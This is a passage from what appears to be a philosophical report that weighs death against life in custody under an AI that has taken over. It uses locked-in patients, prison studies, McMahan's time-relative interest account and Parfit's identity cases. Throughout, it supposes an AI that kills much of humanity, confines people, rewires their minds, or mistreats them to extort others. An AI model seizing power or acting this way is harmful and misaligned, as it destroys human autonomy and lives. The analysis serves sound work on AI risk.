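A larger survey, described in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, gave similar results. Of its 65 locked-in patients, 72% said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. In a separate group of 39 patients, nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life six years later. Healthy people expect being locked in to be much worse. In a survey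 that *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites, 35.8% would want treatment withdrawn if they were locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. A 2023 review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, also notes that patients' quality of life tends to be better than carers and relatives assume.

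Locked-in patients have lost far more control over their daily lives than people in custody would have to lose, so their answers are good evidence that life can be worth living even with very little control. But the patients who answer are a select group. People with ALS who refuse ventilation usually die before anyone can interview them, and all 19 Polish patients lived with a carer. Everyone would be in custody, including people who would rather have died and people with nobody to look after them.

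People do not fully recover from some losses. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which well-being never fully recovered, on average, after disability, widowhood or divorce, while the gains from marriage or a new job largely faded. A takeover that killed half of humanity would leave almost every survivor bereaved, and their grief might make life in custody worse for much longer than the loss of power would.

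#### Prisoners

Prison is closer to custody in that prisoners live under the control of people they did not choose. *Pain, Suffering, and Jury Awards* (2021) uses the compensation that juries give to wrongly convicted people to estimate the harm of imprisonment in dollars. The first day comes to over $50,000, the first year to about $1.5 million, and the tenth year to about $350,000. The lower figure for the tenth year would make sense if prisoners adapt, but these figures come from juries judging someone else's imprisonment afterwards.

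Four researchers writing for Inquest asked members of the public to imagine two harms and choose the worse one. Respondents often judged even a few days in prison to be as harmful as being the victim of a serious crime. *Optimizing Criminal Behavior and the Disutility of Prison* (2017) uses bank robbers' choices between staying to collect more money and leaving before the police arrive to estimate how much each robber dislikes prison. Because these robbers chose to risk prison, they may mind it less than other people would.

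None of these studies compares prison with death, so turning their results into quality weights requires an extra assumption. If an ordinary good year is worth $500,000, for example, the first year of wrongful imprisonment is as bad as losing three good years, which gives it a weight of 1 − 3 = −2. The tenth year has a weight of 0.3. If a good year is worth $1 million instead, the weights are −0.5 and 0.65. Because the weights depend so much on an arbitrary price, we can't tell from jury awards whether a year in prison is worse than death.

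Prison also separates people from their families, jobs and homes while everyone else carries on as before. Custody might not separate people from any of these, and they would have no free people to envy. The prison studies are therefore a better guide to custody in which the AI confines people than to custody in which it leaves them at home.

### Custody worse than death

All of this evidence comes from places where somebody cared how the person was doing, or at least where laws limited how badly anyone could treat them. An AI might have no concern for humans and face no such limits. Soares warns that even if it cared about humans a little, its other goals might distort that concern.

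Sotala and Gloor explain why an AI with slightly distorted human values could be worse than one completely indifferent to them. In their ranking of misfortunes that befall one person, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is "hellish", one step beyond terminal. They worry about *flawed realization*, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but makes a mistake that ruins the result. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could give similar weight to purity or punishment. An AI with entirely alien goals would have no reason to care about either, and would probably let people die.

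The main reason to expect people to survive is that an AI might care about humans a little, but that is also a reason to expect some terrible forms of custody. If an AI spares people because someone else offers it something in return, their lives may be better, since whoever wants them alive probably also wants them to live decently. But Sotala and Gloor also point out that an AI might mistreat people to extort an opponent who cares about suffering.

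There is good evidence that some lives are worse than death. According to Sotala and Gloor, *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) found that most of the seriously ill patients surveyed considered incontinence, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed each worse than death. The locked-in patients have adapted to losses at least as severe, which is a reason to distrust such predictions. Stronger evidence is that some people who are actually in terrible conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

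#### A gamble on custody

Suppose, for illustration, that custody has a 90% chance of a quality weight of 0.5 and a 10% chance of −5. At −5, one year is bad enough to cancel out five ordinary good years. The average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 a year,

or −2.5 good years over 50 years. Compared with a free life worth 50, the 30-year-old loses 50 by dying and 52.5 by taking the gamble, so death is the smaller loss, even though custody is very likely to be worth living. The break-even chance of the bad outcome is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. The result also depends on how low we allow the weight to go and on whether people can leave.

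| Treatment of the 10% chance | Average value of 50 years in custody, in good years |
| --- | --- |
| Weight of −5 for all 50 years | −2.5 |
| Weight limited to −1 | 17.5 |
| Weight limited to 0, as with DALYs | 22.5 |
| Weight of −5, but people can choose to die after one year | 22 |

Schneider explains that negative weights have no natural lower bound, and that health economists usually cut them off at −1, rather arbitrarily, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the average. In this gamble, the cut-off changes the expected result of staying alive from a small loss to a gain of 17.5 good years, so anyone who uses it should have a reason to think that nothing in custody could be worse than −1.

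The last row shows how valuable the ability to die would be. If people can end their lives after a year, the worst outcome is as bad as losing 5 good years instead of 250, and the gamble becomes well worth taking. An AI that kept people from harming themselves, perhaps out of a distorted concern for their survival, would remove this protection.

Sotala and Gloor (2017) focus on lives worse than death, while Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves them out by using only positive quality weights. His formula for diminishing value also doesn't work for negative totals, so it would need a separate rule to cover such lives.

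The calculation also assumes that people are neutral about risk. A cautious person might refuse the gamble even if the chance of the bad outcome were 5%. Sotala and Gloor describe a stronger intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Someone who accepts this without exception would prefer death to custody with any chance of torture. But ordinary life also carries a slight chance of torture, and almost nobody considers that a reason to die now.

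### Whose opinion of custody to use

Asking people today how much they would hate living under an AI measures their dislike of the idea, and the studies of patients suggest that their answers would exaggerate how bad custody would be to live in. If so, using those answers as quality weights would understate the harm of being killed. For example, if people now gave custody 0.2 and its real value were 0.6, we would put the 30-year-old's loss from being killed at 10 good years instead of 30.

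People's present values still count for something. On a desire theory, it matters that the 30-year-old wants humans to be free, and that desire might survive decades of comfort. This is one reason to choose a weight below 1, but we can't infer from it how the person would feel on an ordinary day in custody, with friends to see and something to do.

The opposite mistake is to accept the reports of people whom the AI has altered to approve of it. They might all rate their lives at 1 or higher, which would put the loss from death at 50 good years or more. Locked-in patients who come to value their lives do so through their own experience and reflection. An AI that rewires people to be satisfied has determined their answer for them, and may have changed them so much that it is unclear whose life they are rating. On a hedonist view, altered people's pleasure would still count if it were real,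 but their reports would not be good evidence that it was.

The most useful reports would come from people who had lived in custody for several years, whose minds the AI had not altered, and who could complain safely. If the AI punished complaints, high ratings would be very weak evidence of a good life, even if it had left people's minds alone.

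## Weighting the loss by psychological connection

If the 30-year-old would otherwise live 50 more years in custody at a quality weight of 0.6, they would lose the equivalent of 30 good years by being killed. But in the last of those 50 years they would be 79, and might have forgotten most of what happened at 30 and want quite different things. The time-relative interest account gives such years less weight. McMahan bases the account on a claim about why people have reason to care about their own futures.

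### The divided brain

Most people assume you have a special reason to care about tomorrow's toothache because you are the one who will have it. On this view, identity (being one and the same person over time) makes self-interested concern rational. Derek Parfit rejected this view because of a thought experiment, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023).

A man is dying from injuries to his body, but both halves of his upper brain are healthy. His two identical brothers have working bodies and brain stems but have lost their upper brains. A surgeon puts one half of the man's upper brain into each brother. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories, beliefs and character, and each convinced he is that man.

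People can survive losing half the upper brain, so if the surgeon had transplanted one half and the other had been lost, the man would have lived on in his brother's body. With two successful transplants, he can't be both survivors, because they are two different people. *O dano da morte* (Dossena, 2024) explains that he can't be only one of them either, because nothing about either survivor gives that one a better claim to be him. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist. Yet the operation is hardly as bad for him as an ordinary death, since his relation to each survivor contains nearly everything that would have made a single transplant worth having. So what matters is the set of relations that normally make up identity, rather than identity itself.

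In real life these relations hold only within one person's life, but the distinction still matters because identity is all or nothing, whereas the relations come in degrees. If identity is what matters, the 30-year-old has equal reason to care about every future year, but if the relations are what matter, this person can reasonably care less about years to which they have weaker ties.

The thought experiment supports the claim that identity isn't what matters better than it supports the discount. The dying man has strong ties to both survivors, so his case doesn't test the effect of weak ties. Someone could agree with Parfit about identity and still hold that an unbroken chain of memory and character from age 30 to 79 is enough for full concern. The argument for a discount depends more on what people believe about the deaths of infants.

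### Three relations and a formula

McMahan thinks three relations give people reason to care about their own futures. *Psychological connections* are direct links, such as an experience and a later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction, or a belief or character trait that lasts. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of these links. A 79-year-old may remember nothing from age 30 but remember being 55, and may have remembered being 30 at that age. *Continuity of consciousness* is the survival of the brain's capacity for consciousness, which could remain even if everything else in the mind were erased. McMahan thinks this last relation gives people little or no reason to care about distant benefits.

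*The Ethics of Killing* says that the strength of the psychological ties over a period depends on how much of a person's mental life lasts through it, how rich that mental life is, and how far earlier and later mental states refer to each other. Someone who plans a book at 30 and is writing it at 35 has a strong tie of the last kind.

A person's interest in a future benefit then depends on how good the benefit would be when it arrived, and on how strongly the person now is related to the person who would receive it. McMahan doesn't say how to combine the two, but the simplest way is to multiply them for each year and add up the results:

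loss from death = (*q*₁ × *c*₁) + (*q*₂ × *c*₂) + (*q*₃ × *c*₃) + …

Here *q* is the quality weight of each year the person would have lived, and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person at the time of death is connected to the self who would have lived that year. A year with a quality weight of 0.6 and a connection of 0.5 counts as 0.3 of a good year. If every *c* is 1, the formula gives the same answer as the life comparative account.

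In his book, McMahan mentions other things that can make death worse, including what someone has invested in the future and whether death interrupts the story of their life. Dossena leaves these out, partly because it is hard to see how they could affect the strength of the interest independently of the other two factors. Dossena also notes that McMahan leaves them out of his recent work.

### Why an infant loses less than a young adult

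On the life comparative account, the worst time to die is just after we begin to exist, when the most life remains. McMahan believes we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, he finds it implausible that dying is worse for a fetus at 28 weeks than for a teenager. He also criticises the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm from illness and early death worldwide, because it implies that saving some very premature infants takes priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

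The time-relative interest account avoids this result. A newborn has no plans, doesn't know that it has a future, and would later remember nothing of its first days, so the life it loses is almost like somebody else's. *Age and Death* (Millum 2015) uses an arbitrarily chosen weight of 0.25 for a newborn. A newborn who would have had 80 ordinary good years therefore loses 80 × 0.25 = 20, while a 30-year-old with a weight of 1 and 50 such years ahead loses 50.

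On this account the loss is small at birth, grows as the child's mind develops, and eventually shrinks as fewer years remain. McMahan was unsure when the loss peaks and whether the peak is really a plateau, though he saw a case for putting it before adolescence. Millum thinks five-year-olds' minds are already developed enough, since they understand the past and the future, have lasting memories and close friends, and may have interests that will stay with them for life. He argues that denying this would commit us to an elitist view of how sophisticated people's projects must be before their futures matter. His argument is persuasive about children's interests in general. But a five-year-old will share fewer beliefs and traits with the adult they become than a 25-year-old will share with the same person at 45, and on McMahan's criteria that should reduce the weight of the child's loss at least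 somewhat.

#### What people believe about miscarriage

Much of the evidence for the account comes from how people treat deaths before birth. According to Millum, the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with about 2.5 million other deaths. Most people believe we begin to exist at conception. If they also thought death was as bad for an embryo as the life comparative account implies, they would presumably want far more research into preventing miscarriage.

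Ben Bradley, who defends the life comparative account, attacked a different argument of McMahan's. McMahan had written that if the account were true, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds. Bradley replied that it isn't always important to prevent a great harm. Suppose you cure someone's fatal disease, and ten years later they die of something else, which deprives them of another ten years. They couldn't have suffered that later loss without your cure, but they have no complaint against you, because they wouldn't have had those further ten years without it either. Millum accepts this reply and notes that McMahan makes the same point elsewhere in his book. But the reply doesn't defeat the argument from miscarriage, because medical research could give a full life to some fetuses that would otherwise be miscarried, rather than just prevent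 them from existing.

Bradley also suggested that death might harm a fetus enormously but that the harm matters less morally, perhaps because a fetus has a lower moral status. Millum answers that people usually judge how much a harm matters by how large it is, and that hardly anyone seems to think miscarriages are immense harms that we can ignore. This fairly describes what people think, though low spending is only moderate evidence for it. Many embryos die before anyone knows about the pregnancy, so people could be overlooking these deaths rather than judging them minor.

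### A weight that rises with age

McMahan gives no numbers for the strength of connection. Plant and colleagues, at the Happier Lives Institute, use a simple model in which connection starts six months after conception, rises steadily until it is complete, and then stays there. They try three ages for full connection. The 65 more years a five-year-old would have lived count as 65 if connection is complete at 5, 21 if it is complete at 15, and 12 if it is complete at 25.

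The purpose of their study was to find out how much such choices affect comparisons between charities. They compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and so mainly saves lives, with StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression. On the assumptions most favourable to saving lives, bednets did 1.3 times as much good per dollar as therapy. On the least favourable, therapy did 12 times as much good as bednets. (The more detailed figures for the favourable case, 90 units of well-being per $1,000 for bednets and 77 for therapy, give a ratio closer to 1.2.)

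Bednets beat therapy only on the life comparative account with the neutral point below 1 on the 0–10 life satisfaction scale. On the time-relative interest account, therapy was 1.1 to 12.5 times as good as bednets across every reported combination of assumptions. One reason is that 58% of the people who die of malaria are under five, and this account reduces the loss most at those ages. The institute has since revised its estimates for the charities, so the exact ratios are out of date, but the study is still good evidence that the choice of account can reverse a practical ranking.

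This method doesn't change the result for the 30-year-old. Connection is already complete at 25, so this person still loses 30 good years by being killed rather than kept in custody. The method accounts for how developed a mind is at death but not for how much it would have changed afterwards, so it gives the year at 31 and the year at 79 the same weight.

### A weight that fades into the future

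The other way to quantify the account is to let the connection weaken with each year between the person who dies and the later self. If it weakens by, say, 2% a year, a year of life 35 years away counts for about half as much as the same year now. The 30-year-old's 50 years then count as about 32, so at a quality weight of 0.6 death deprives this person of about 19 good years instead of 30.

The fade has a much larger effect on very long lives. In Bostrom's model of whether to launch a superintelligence, people face a constant yearly risk of death, so we can simply add the fade to that risk. An expectation of 40 more years means a risk of 2.5% a year. Adding the fade gives 4.5%, and 1 / 0.045 is about 22. For an expectation of 1,400 years, the same calculation gives

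1 / (1/1,400 + 0.02) ≈ 48.

The launch now offers 48 weighted years instead of 22, where it used to offer 1,400 instead of 40. The highest chance of immediate death for everyone at which launching would still benefit the average person therefore falls from 97% to about 54%. Other rates of fading, which are also illustrations, give these results:

| Yearly fade in connection | 40 expected years count as | 1,400 expected years count as | Highest risk worth taking |
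| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.5% | 33 | 175 | 81% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 69% |
| 2% | 22 | 48 | 54% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% |

If psychological connection fades by 2% a year, the rest of a person's life can't count for more than 50 years at full weight, however long it lasts. A cure for ageing would therefore add much less to what people lose by being killed than it would if connection didn't fade. For the 30-year-old, 1,400 expected years in custody would be worth about 1.5 times as much as living to 80, rather than 28 times.

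These results assume that connection eventually fades to almost nothing. It might level off instead, perhaps because a chain of overlapping memories links the person to their self centuries later. If it faded by 2% a year towards a minimum of 0.1, 40 expected years would count as 24 and 1,400 as about 183, and the threshold would rise again, to 87%. The minimum makes little difference over a life of ordinary length, but over many centuries it matters more than the rate of fading, and nobody has evidence about people that old.

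#### Fading connection and impatience

A fade of 2% a year is calculated in the same way as a discount rate of 2% a year, but Bostrom's discount rate represents pure impatience, whereas the fade represents how much a person changes.

Discounting for impatience and discounting for weaker psychological connection give different results if time passes and the person stays the same. Suppose an AI freezes the 30-year-old for a century, and this person wakes up unchanged. With an impatience of 2% a year, the life that follows is worth only about 14% of what it would have been worth without the delay. On McMahan's account, it keeps its full value if the frozen brain preserves the person's memories and character. McMahan says that memories connect people to their past even while they are asleep or under anaesthetic, and the same is presumably true while they are frozen.

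A single yearly rate therefore only roughly approximates psychological connection. People probably change faster between 8 and 18 than between 48 and 58, so the weight given to future years should fall faster for a child than for someone in middle age. A person with dementia may lose connections quickly at any age. A discount for impatience would use the same rate for all of these people.

### When to measure the interest

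A person's interest in staying alive can be weak at one age and strong at another. Broome argued in an earlier book that this makes McMahan's account incoherent. For example, a doctor has two patients, a newborn and a young adult, each with a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless she treats it now. She can treat only one. The adult now has the stronger interest in living, but in thirty years the newborn will be 30 and have more life left to lose than the other patient. So the doctor should apparently save the adult now, then reverse her decision, if she can, when the deaths are about to occur.

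Millum answers that we should measure each patient's interest at the time that patient would die, no matter when the doctor has to act. The newborn would die at 30, so the doctor should treat the newborn. McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that the objection had rested on a misinterpretation. Dossena replies similarly to the objection and to two newer counterexamples, giving weight to interests that people will have later whatever we choose now. So if an AI kept a newborn in custody for thirty years and then killed them, the victim would lose what a 30-year-old loses.

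The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a related problem about people who have held an interest for a long time. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old die, and each would have had twenty more equally happy years. The 40-year-old has had an interest in those years at twice as many moments. Adding up the interests from every moment would make the older person's death seem far worse, which can't be right. Chappell's solution is to count only the strongest interest the person ever has in the event. For a death, this is usually the interest at the time of death, so the solution usually gives the same result as Millum's rule.

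Broome's more recent objection, as McMahan reports it, is that the account leads to a circular ranking of lives. He divides a life into three stages and scores each for well-being. A life of (1, −1, 4) is better than a life of (1, 1, 1), because its total is 4 rather than 3, and (1, 1, 1) is better than dying after the first stage. Suppose that someone at the end of the first stage is fully connected to the second but has a connection of only 0.2 to the third. The rest of the (1, −1, 4) life is then worth −1 + (0.2 × 4) = −0.2 to them, so dying now seems better than continuing that life, even though it has the highest total of the three.

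McMahan replies that the first two judgements compare whole lives, whereas the last is about what is in a person's interest at one moment. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that his account doesn't measure how much worse a shorter life is. With a 2% fade, the 30-year-old's life is still worse by 30 good years if it ends now, and 19 is the strength of this person's interest, at the time of death, in avoiding that outcome. Broome thinks the badness of death should follow from the goodness of lives, so his answer is 30. McMahan thinks only his own account can plausibly explain why dying is a lesser misfortune for a fetus than for an adult. Anyone who reports one of these numbers should say whether it measures how much worse the life is or how strong the person's interest in avoiding that outcome is at the time of death.

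Broome also points out that when he looks back now, he can see how much he would have lost if he had died in infancy. McMahan answers that nobody can frustrate such a backward-looking interest, because if the infant dies, the adult who would have been glad to have survived never exists. He adds that if possible interests of this kind counted, they would give people a moral reason not to use contraception.

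### Interests that do not exist yet

An account that gives a fetus almost no interest in its distant future seems to permit injuring it. Plant and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who takes a drug for her own illness, knowing that it will cause serious birth defects. If the fetus has only a weak interest in its adult life, she seems to do little wrong.

McMahan originally answered that killing a fetus prevents its later interests from ever arising, whereas injuring it frustrates the strong interests of the adult it becomes. He still thinks this answer is right in some cases, but he now thinks it fails in many others, because an early injury can change the whole course of someone's life, including what they come to care about. He has since argued that in those cases injuring a fetus is wrong for much the same reasons as creating a worse-off person when you could have created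 a better-off one. He concedes that most people think the injury is the more serious wrong. This does count against the account, but it affects what we say about fetuses and infants rather than about the 30-year-old, who already has strong interests.

#### Custody for a newborn

A similar problem arises when an AI could either kill a newborn or keep it in custody. Suppose the child would have had 80 good years in freedom, and life in custody has a quality weight of 0.6. In custody, the child loses 0.4 of a good year in each of 80 years, or 32 in total. If killed, the child loses all 80, but a connection weight of 0.25 reduces that loss to 20. Custody therefore seems to be worse for the newborn than death, even though life in custody is well worth living.

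Millum finds the same apparent paradox in medicine, when doctors can save a newborn only by leaving it with a permanent disability. He argues that the calculation mixes two points of view. The 32 includes the interests the child will have throughout its life, while the 20 includes only its interest at birth. When the choice determines whether the child survives, we should use its interest at birth for both outcomes. Life in custody is then worth 80 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 12 good years and death is worth nothing, so custody is better by 12. The figure of 32 is correct for comparing custody with freedom, because the child lives in both cases.

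The 30-year-old's losses from losing power and from being killed added up to the value of their free life. For a newborn, the same two losses add up to 44 (32 plus 12), which is more than the 20 that its whole free life is worth from its point of view at birth.

Millum accepts a stranger result for choices between different children. If one dose of a drug could prevent either blindness in one newborn or death in another, and blindness halves quality of life, then on his view preventing the blindness does twice as much good (40 instead of 20). He adds that we might still have reason to save the child who would otherwise die, because that child is worse off.

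#### Future happiness and future suffering

Nils Holtug objects that McMahan's account relies on *actualism*, the view that interests matter morally only if somebody actually has them at some time. If an infant dies, the interests it would have had as an adult never exist, so on this view they don't matter morally.

McMahan denies that he is an actualist. Actualism can't guide a choice that determines who will exist, and it tends to justify whatever we decide to do. He tests his view on two cases about a fetus that will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. In the first, treatment causes a few weeks of moderate suffering, then some neutral years, then many years of happiness. In the second, it leads to a few pleasant weeks, some neutral years, and then months of intense suffering before death. The fetus has almost no present interest in either distant future. Yet McMahan suspects most people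 would treat it in the first case, and he thinks it would be wrong to treat it in the second.

McMahan concludes that future suffering can give us a reason to act even if the individual has no present connection to it. He is less sure about future happiness, but prefers the view that it gives us a reason too, though a weaker one. This partly concedes Holtug's point. If a newborn's later happiness gives us a reason to save it in addition to its own weak interest, the case for sparing it is stronger than the 12 good years suggest, though McMahan doesn't say by how much.

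The difference between happiness and suffering also matters for adults in very long custody. In the earlier example of 300 pleasant years followed by inescapable tedium at a quality weight of −0.4, the total was about −290 good years. If we apply a 2% fade to all of it, the bad centuries count for almost nothing and the total becomes about +29. If we fade only the good years and count the suffering in full, the total is about −420. McMahan allows happiness to offset suffering even when it gives us no reason to keep someone alive, so his view would probably put the total between −290 and −420. Treating this future as good merely because the misery starts late would be a serious mistake, and that is a strong reason not to fade suffering in the same way as happiness.

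McMahan has announced two books that should deal with these problems at length, but neither seems to have appeared. In his 2023 essay he said he was writing *The Ethics of Creating, Preserving, and Ending Lives*, and he still is, according to his profile at Corpus Christi College, Oxford, which has been updated since he gave up his professorship in October 2024. The University of Oxford's *Jeff McMahan* page, which lists a 2025 book about Parfit as published, lists *The Values of Lives* as still in press. *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) therefore remains his only book-length statement of the account, and his later essays revise parts of it.

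### Alex and Ben

Tim Campbell argues in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* (2019) that the account leads to inconsistent choices between people. In his example, Alex and Ben are newborns with a fatal disease, and doctors can deliver only one of three medicines.

| Medicine | Alex dies at | Ben dies at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, the doctors should choose Y, which gives Alex 30 years and takes nothing from Ben. If only Y and Z are available, anyone who thinks that death is much worse for a young adult than for a newborn should choose Z, which saves Alex from dying at 30, though Ben dies at birth. If only X and Z are available, X is better, because 80 years for one newborn is better than 70 for another. So on this view, Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z.

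Someone with these preferences might pay a little to swap X for Y, a little more to swap Y for Z, and more again to swap Z for X, and would end up poorer with the medicine they started with. Campbell admits that people might avoid this by thinking ahead, but he also objects that the preferences make irrelevant options matter. If the doctors are about to deliver Z instead of Y, he sees no reason for them to change their minds because X has become available too. He concludes that we should stop giving young adults priority over newborns.

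McMahan accepts the circle and argues that it is harmless. Compared with X, the 30 years that Alex gets from Y are like the gift of a life to someone who would otherwise not have existed. Compared with Z, Y cuts Alex's life short by 40 years, at an age when Alex will have a strong interest in going on. Because Y counts as a gain in one comparison and a loss in the other, he thinks we shouldn't expect the rankings to form a single order from best to worst. With all three medicines available, he would choose Y, since Ben does as well as possible and Alex can't reasonably complain. If the doctors ruled out Y because of the harm to Alex, they should then choose X over Z, and Alex would die at birth.

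This explains how the circle arises but does less to show that it is harmless. The doctors still have to change from Z to Y when X becomes available, even though they wouldn't choose X. The life comparative account avoids this problem because it ranks Y first with 110 years of life, then X with 80 and Z with 70, whichever medicines are available.

Campbell's circle arises only when we choose which of two people to save, so it doesn't undermine the figure of 19 good years for one 30-year-old whom an AI either kills or keeps in custody. It is more of a problem if an AI would spare only some people and we want to rank the possible groups of survivors, especially if some of the people are infants.

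## When custody changes the person

So far, this report has assumed that the 30-year-old in custody changes gradually, as people ordinarily do. An AI with total power could change someone far more in an afternoon. It might alter people's brains to make them adore it, or scan their brains, destroying them in the process, and run the scans as software. How much someone would lose if the AI killed them instead depends on how much reason they have to care about whoever would exist after the change.

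### Greenblatt's definition of death

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts such a change as death if it is made without the person's informed consent and either they would consider it at least as bad as death or it effectively makes them "an extremely different person". He has in mind people who end up with wildly different preferences and act very differently as a result. He also counts digital copying without consent as death if the person would object to it on reflection, even if they object to what happens to the copy afterwards. He doesn't count copying that people agree to or would accept on reflection.

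He thinks rewiring is unlikely, so it adds little to his estimate that about half of people would die. But whether rewired people count as dead makes a big difference to what each of them loses. If they do, nothing good in their later lives counts in favour of the AI having spared them.

Greenblatt's definition combines how much someone has changed with whether they agreed to the change. Suppose an AI gives two people the same new personality, and only one of them asked for it. Under the definition, the one who didn't ask has died, even though both have changed equally. This makes sense for counting what AI systems do to people against their will, but it is an odd way to measure how much of a person is left.

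McMahan's account partly supports him. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan argues that we continue to exist as long as enough of the brain survives to support consciousness, so even someone who has lost all their memories, beliefs and character is still alive. Rewiring is therefore not death, but it can greatly weaken a person's interest in the life that follows. McMahan's account also gives a reason to care about consent. If you set out to become braver and succeed, your earlier desire and its fulfilment form a new link between your past and present selves, and he thinks such links can unify a life more deeply than a character that never changes. A new personality may therefore leave someone more connected to their former self if they chose it than if an AI imposed it. This has limits, since McMahan doubts that suddenly becoming like a god would be in a person's interest.

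Everyday talk about becoming "a different person" is a poor guide to connection. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes Kevin Tobia's finding that people are more willing to say someone is still the same person after a large change for the better than after a smaller change for the worse. By that standard, an AI that made people kind would count as killing fewer of them than one that made them spiteful, even if it altered both groups equally. The connection weight should cover only how much of the person remains, because the quality weight already covers whether a change makes life better or worse, and we would otherwise count that twice.

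### Would you take the Cure?

McMahan tests how much connection matters with a case he calls the Cure. You are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years but cause no pain or disability. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, but you would forget your whole past, and your character and values would change radically. Those sixty years would be better overall than your entire life without the treatment. McMahan expects most people to be at least sceptical about taking it and many to be deeply opposed. He thinks the best explanation is that the later person would be a complete stranger to your present self.

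The Cure gives a rough idea of how low the connection weight could be. If every year is equally good, someone who refuses the treatment must think that the sixty years after it count for less than five years without it, so their weight must be below 5/60, or about 0.08. Someone who sets the weight at 0.2 should accept the treatment, because the sixty years would count as twelve.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that an AI could do one of two things to the 30-year-old, who would live another 50 years either way. It could rewire them into a contented admirer, with a quality weight of 0.9 but a connection of only 0.2 to their present self. Or it could keep them in drab custody without altering their mind, with a quality weight of 0.4 and full connection.

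- Rewired: 50 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9 good years
- Unaltered: 50 × 0.4 × 1 = 20 good years

| How we count the later years | Rewired life | Unaltered life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life comparative account | 45 | 20 |
| Time-relative interest account | 9 | 20 |
| Rewiring counts as death | 0 | 20 |

On the time-relative interest account, this person loses 11 good years by being rewired and would lose another 9 by being killed instead. Assuming full connection leaves out the ordinary fading of psychological ties. A fade of 2% a year would reduce the total of 20 to about 13 and the 9 to about 6, so the first figure would still be larger. The rewired life is the better of the two only if the connection is above 0.44. For someone who would refuse the Cure, the rewired life is worth less than 4 good years, which is close to Greenblatt's zero.

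McMahan's argument depends heavily on how people react to this one example. McKerlie (2005) explains why in *The Ethics of Killing*, a review essay with the same title as McMahan's book. If psychological links made you the same person over time, it would be natural to care less about your future as they weakened. But McMahan thinks you can survive without them, so he needs another reason to think they matter, and he relies on examples, above all the Cure. Anyone who would gladly take the treatment has much less reason to discount the rewired life.

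Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, defends a view without any such discount. Her example is Sharon, a painter with recurrent depression who has come to see the illness as something she must endure to be creative. A medication would end the depression but alter her personality, and she would give up art. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships, and look back on taking the medication as an excellent choice. Sharon doesn't want this now, but Hawkins thinks it would be good for her, because a person's future good depends on what they and their world will be like then, not on what they want today.

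If the later years count in full, the 30-year-old should prefer rewiring, by 45 to 20. Hawkins admits that her view, unless qualified, counts too many radical changes as good, and this looks like one of them. Sharon's case is also compatible with McMahan's account. She would keep her memories, so her connection might be 0.7. If the medication raised her quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9, each year would count as 0.63, which is still more than 0.5. A big change can therefore be worthwhile even with a discount for lost connection, but the gain has to be larger to justify it.

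### Replicas and uploads

Digital copying has the opposite problem to rewiring, because the memories and character survive but the brain does not.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth, then builds an exact replica on Mars from new matter. The replica remembers his life, loves his wife and intends to finish his book. Later, a new scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and can talk to his replica by video. They seem to be two different people, since the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Even so, Parfit concludes that he should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival.

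McMahan disagrees, and thinks that an earlier and a later mental state are psychologically connected only if both belong to the same functioning brain matter. If someone painlessly destroyed his body and created a perfect replica, he might care about the replica, but not in the way he cares about his own future.

Suppose the AI uploads the 30-year-old, destroying the brain, and runs the copy for 50 years at a quality weight of 0.6. If Parfit is right and the copy is conscious, this person keeps the equivalent of about 30 good years. If McMahan is right, they keep none, because the upload killed them and any good life the copy has is someone else's.

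Parfit's best argument against requiring the same brain involves a surgeon who replaces every part of his brain with an exact duplicate. In one version, the surgeon replaces a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations. In the other, the surgeon removes all the old parts before putting in any new ones. Parfit can't believe that his survival depends on the order. McMahan replies in *The Ethics of Killing* that both the order and the pace matter. He thinks one operation every six months for fifty years would preserve the brain, much as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but fifty a day for two days probably would not. He suspects there is no right answer about whether the brain would survive two a day for fifty days.

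It is hard to see why a person's whole future should depend on how quickly surgeons replace his brain, or to feel that a duplicate on Mars would be any comfort to the man dying on Earth. McMahan doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He allows that Parfit could reasonably regard replacing the brain all at once as equivalent to ordinary survival, and that he himself could reasonably regard it as equivalent to ordinary death.

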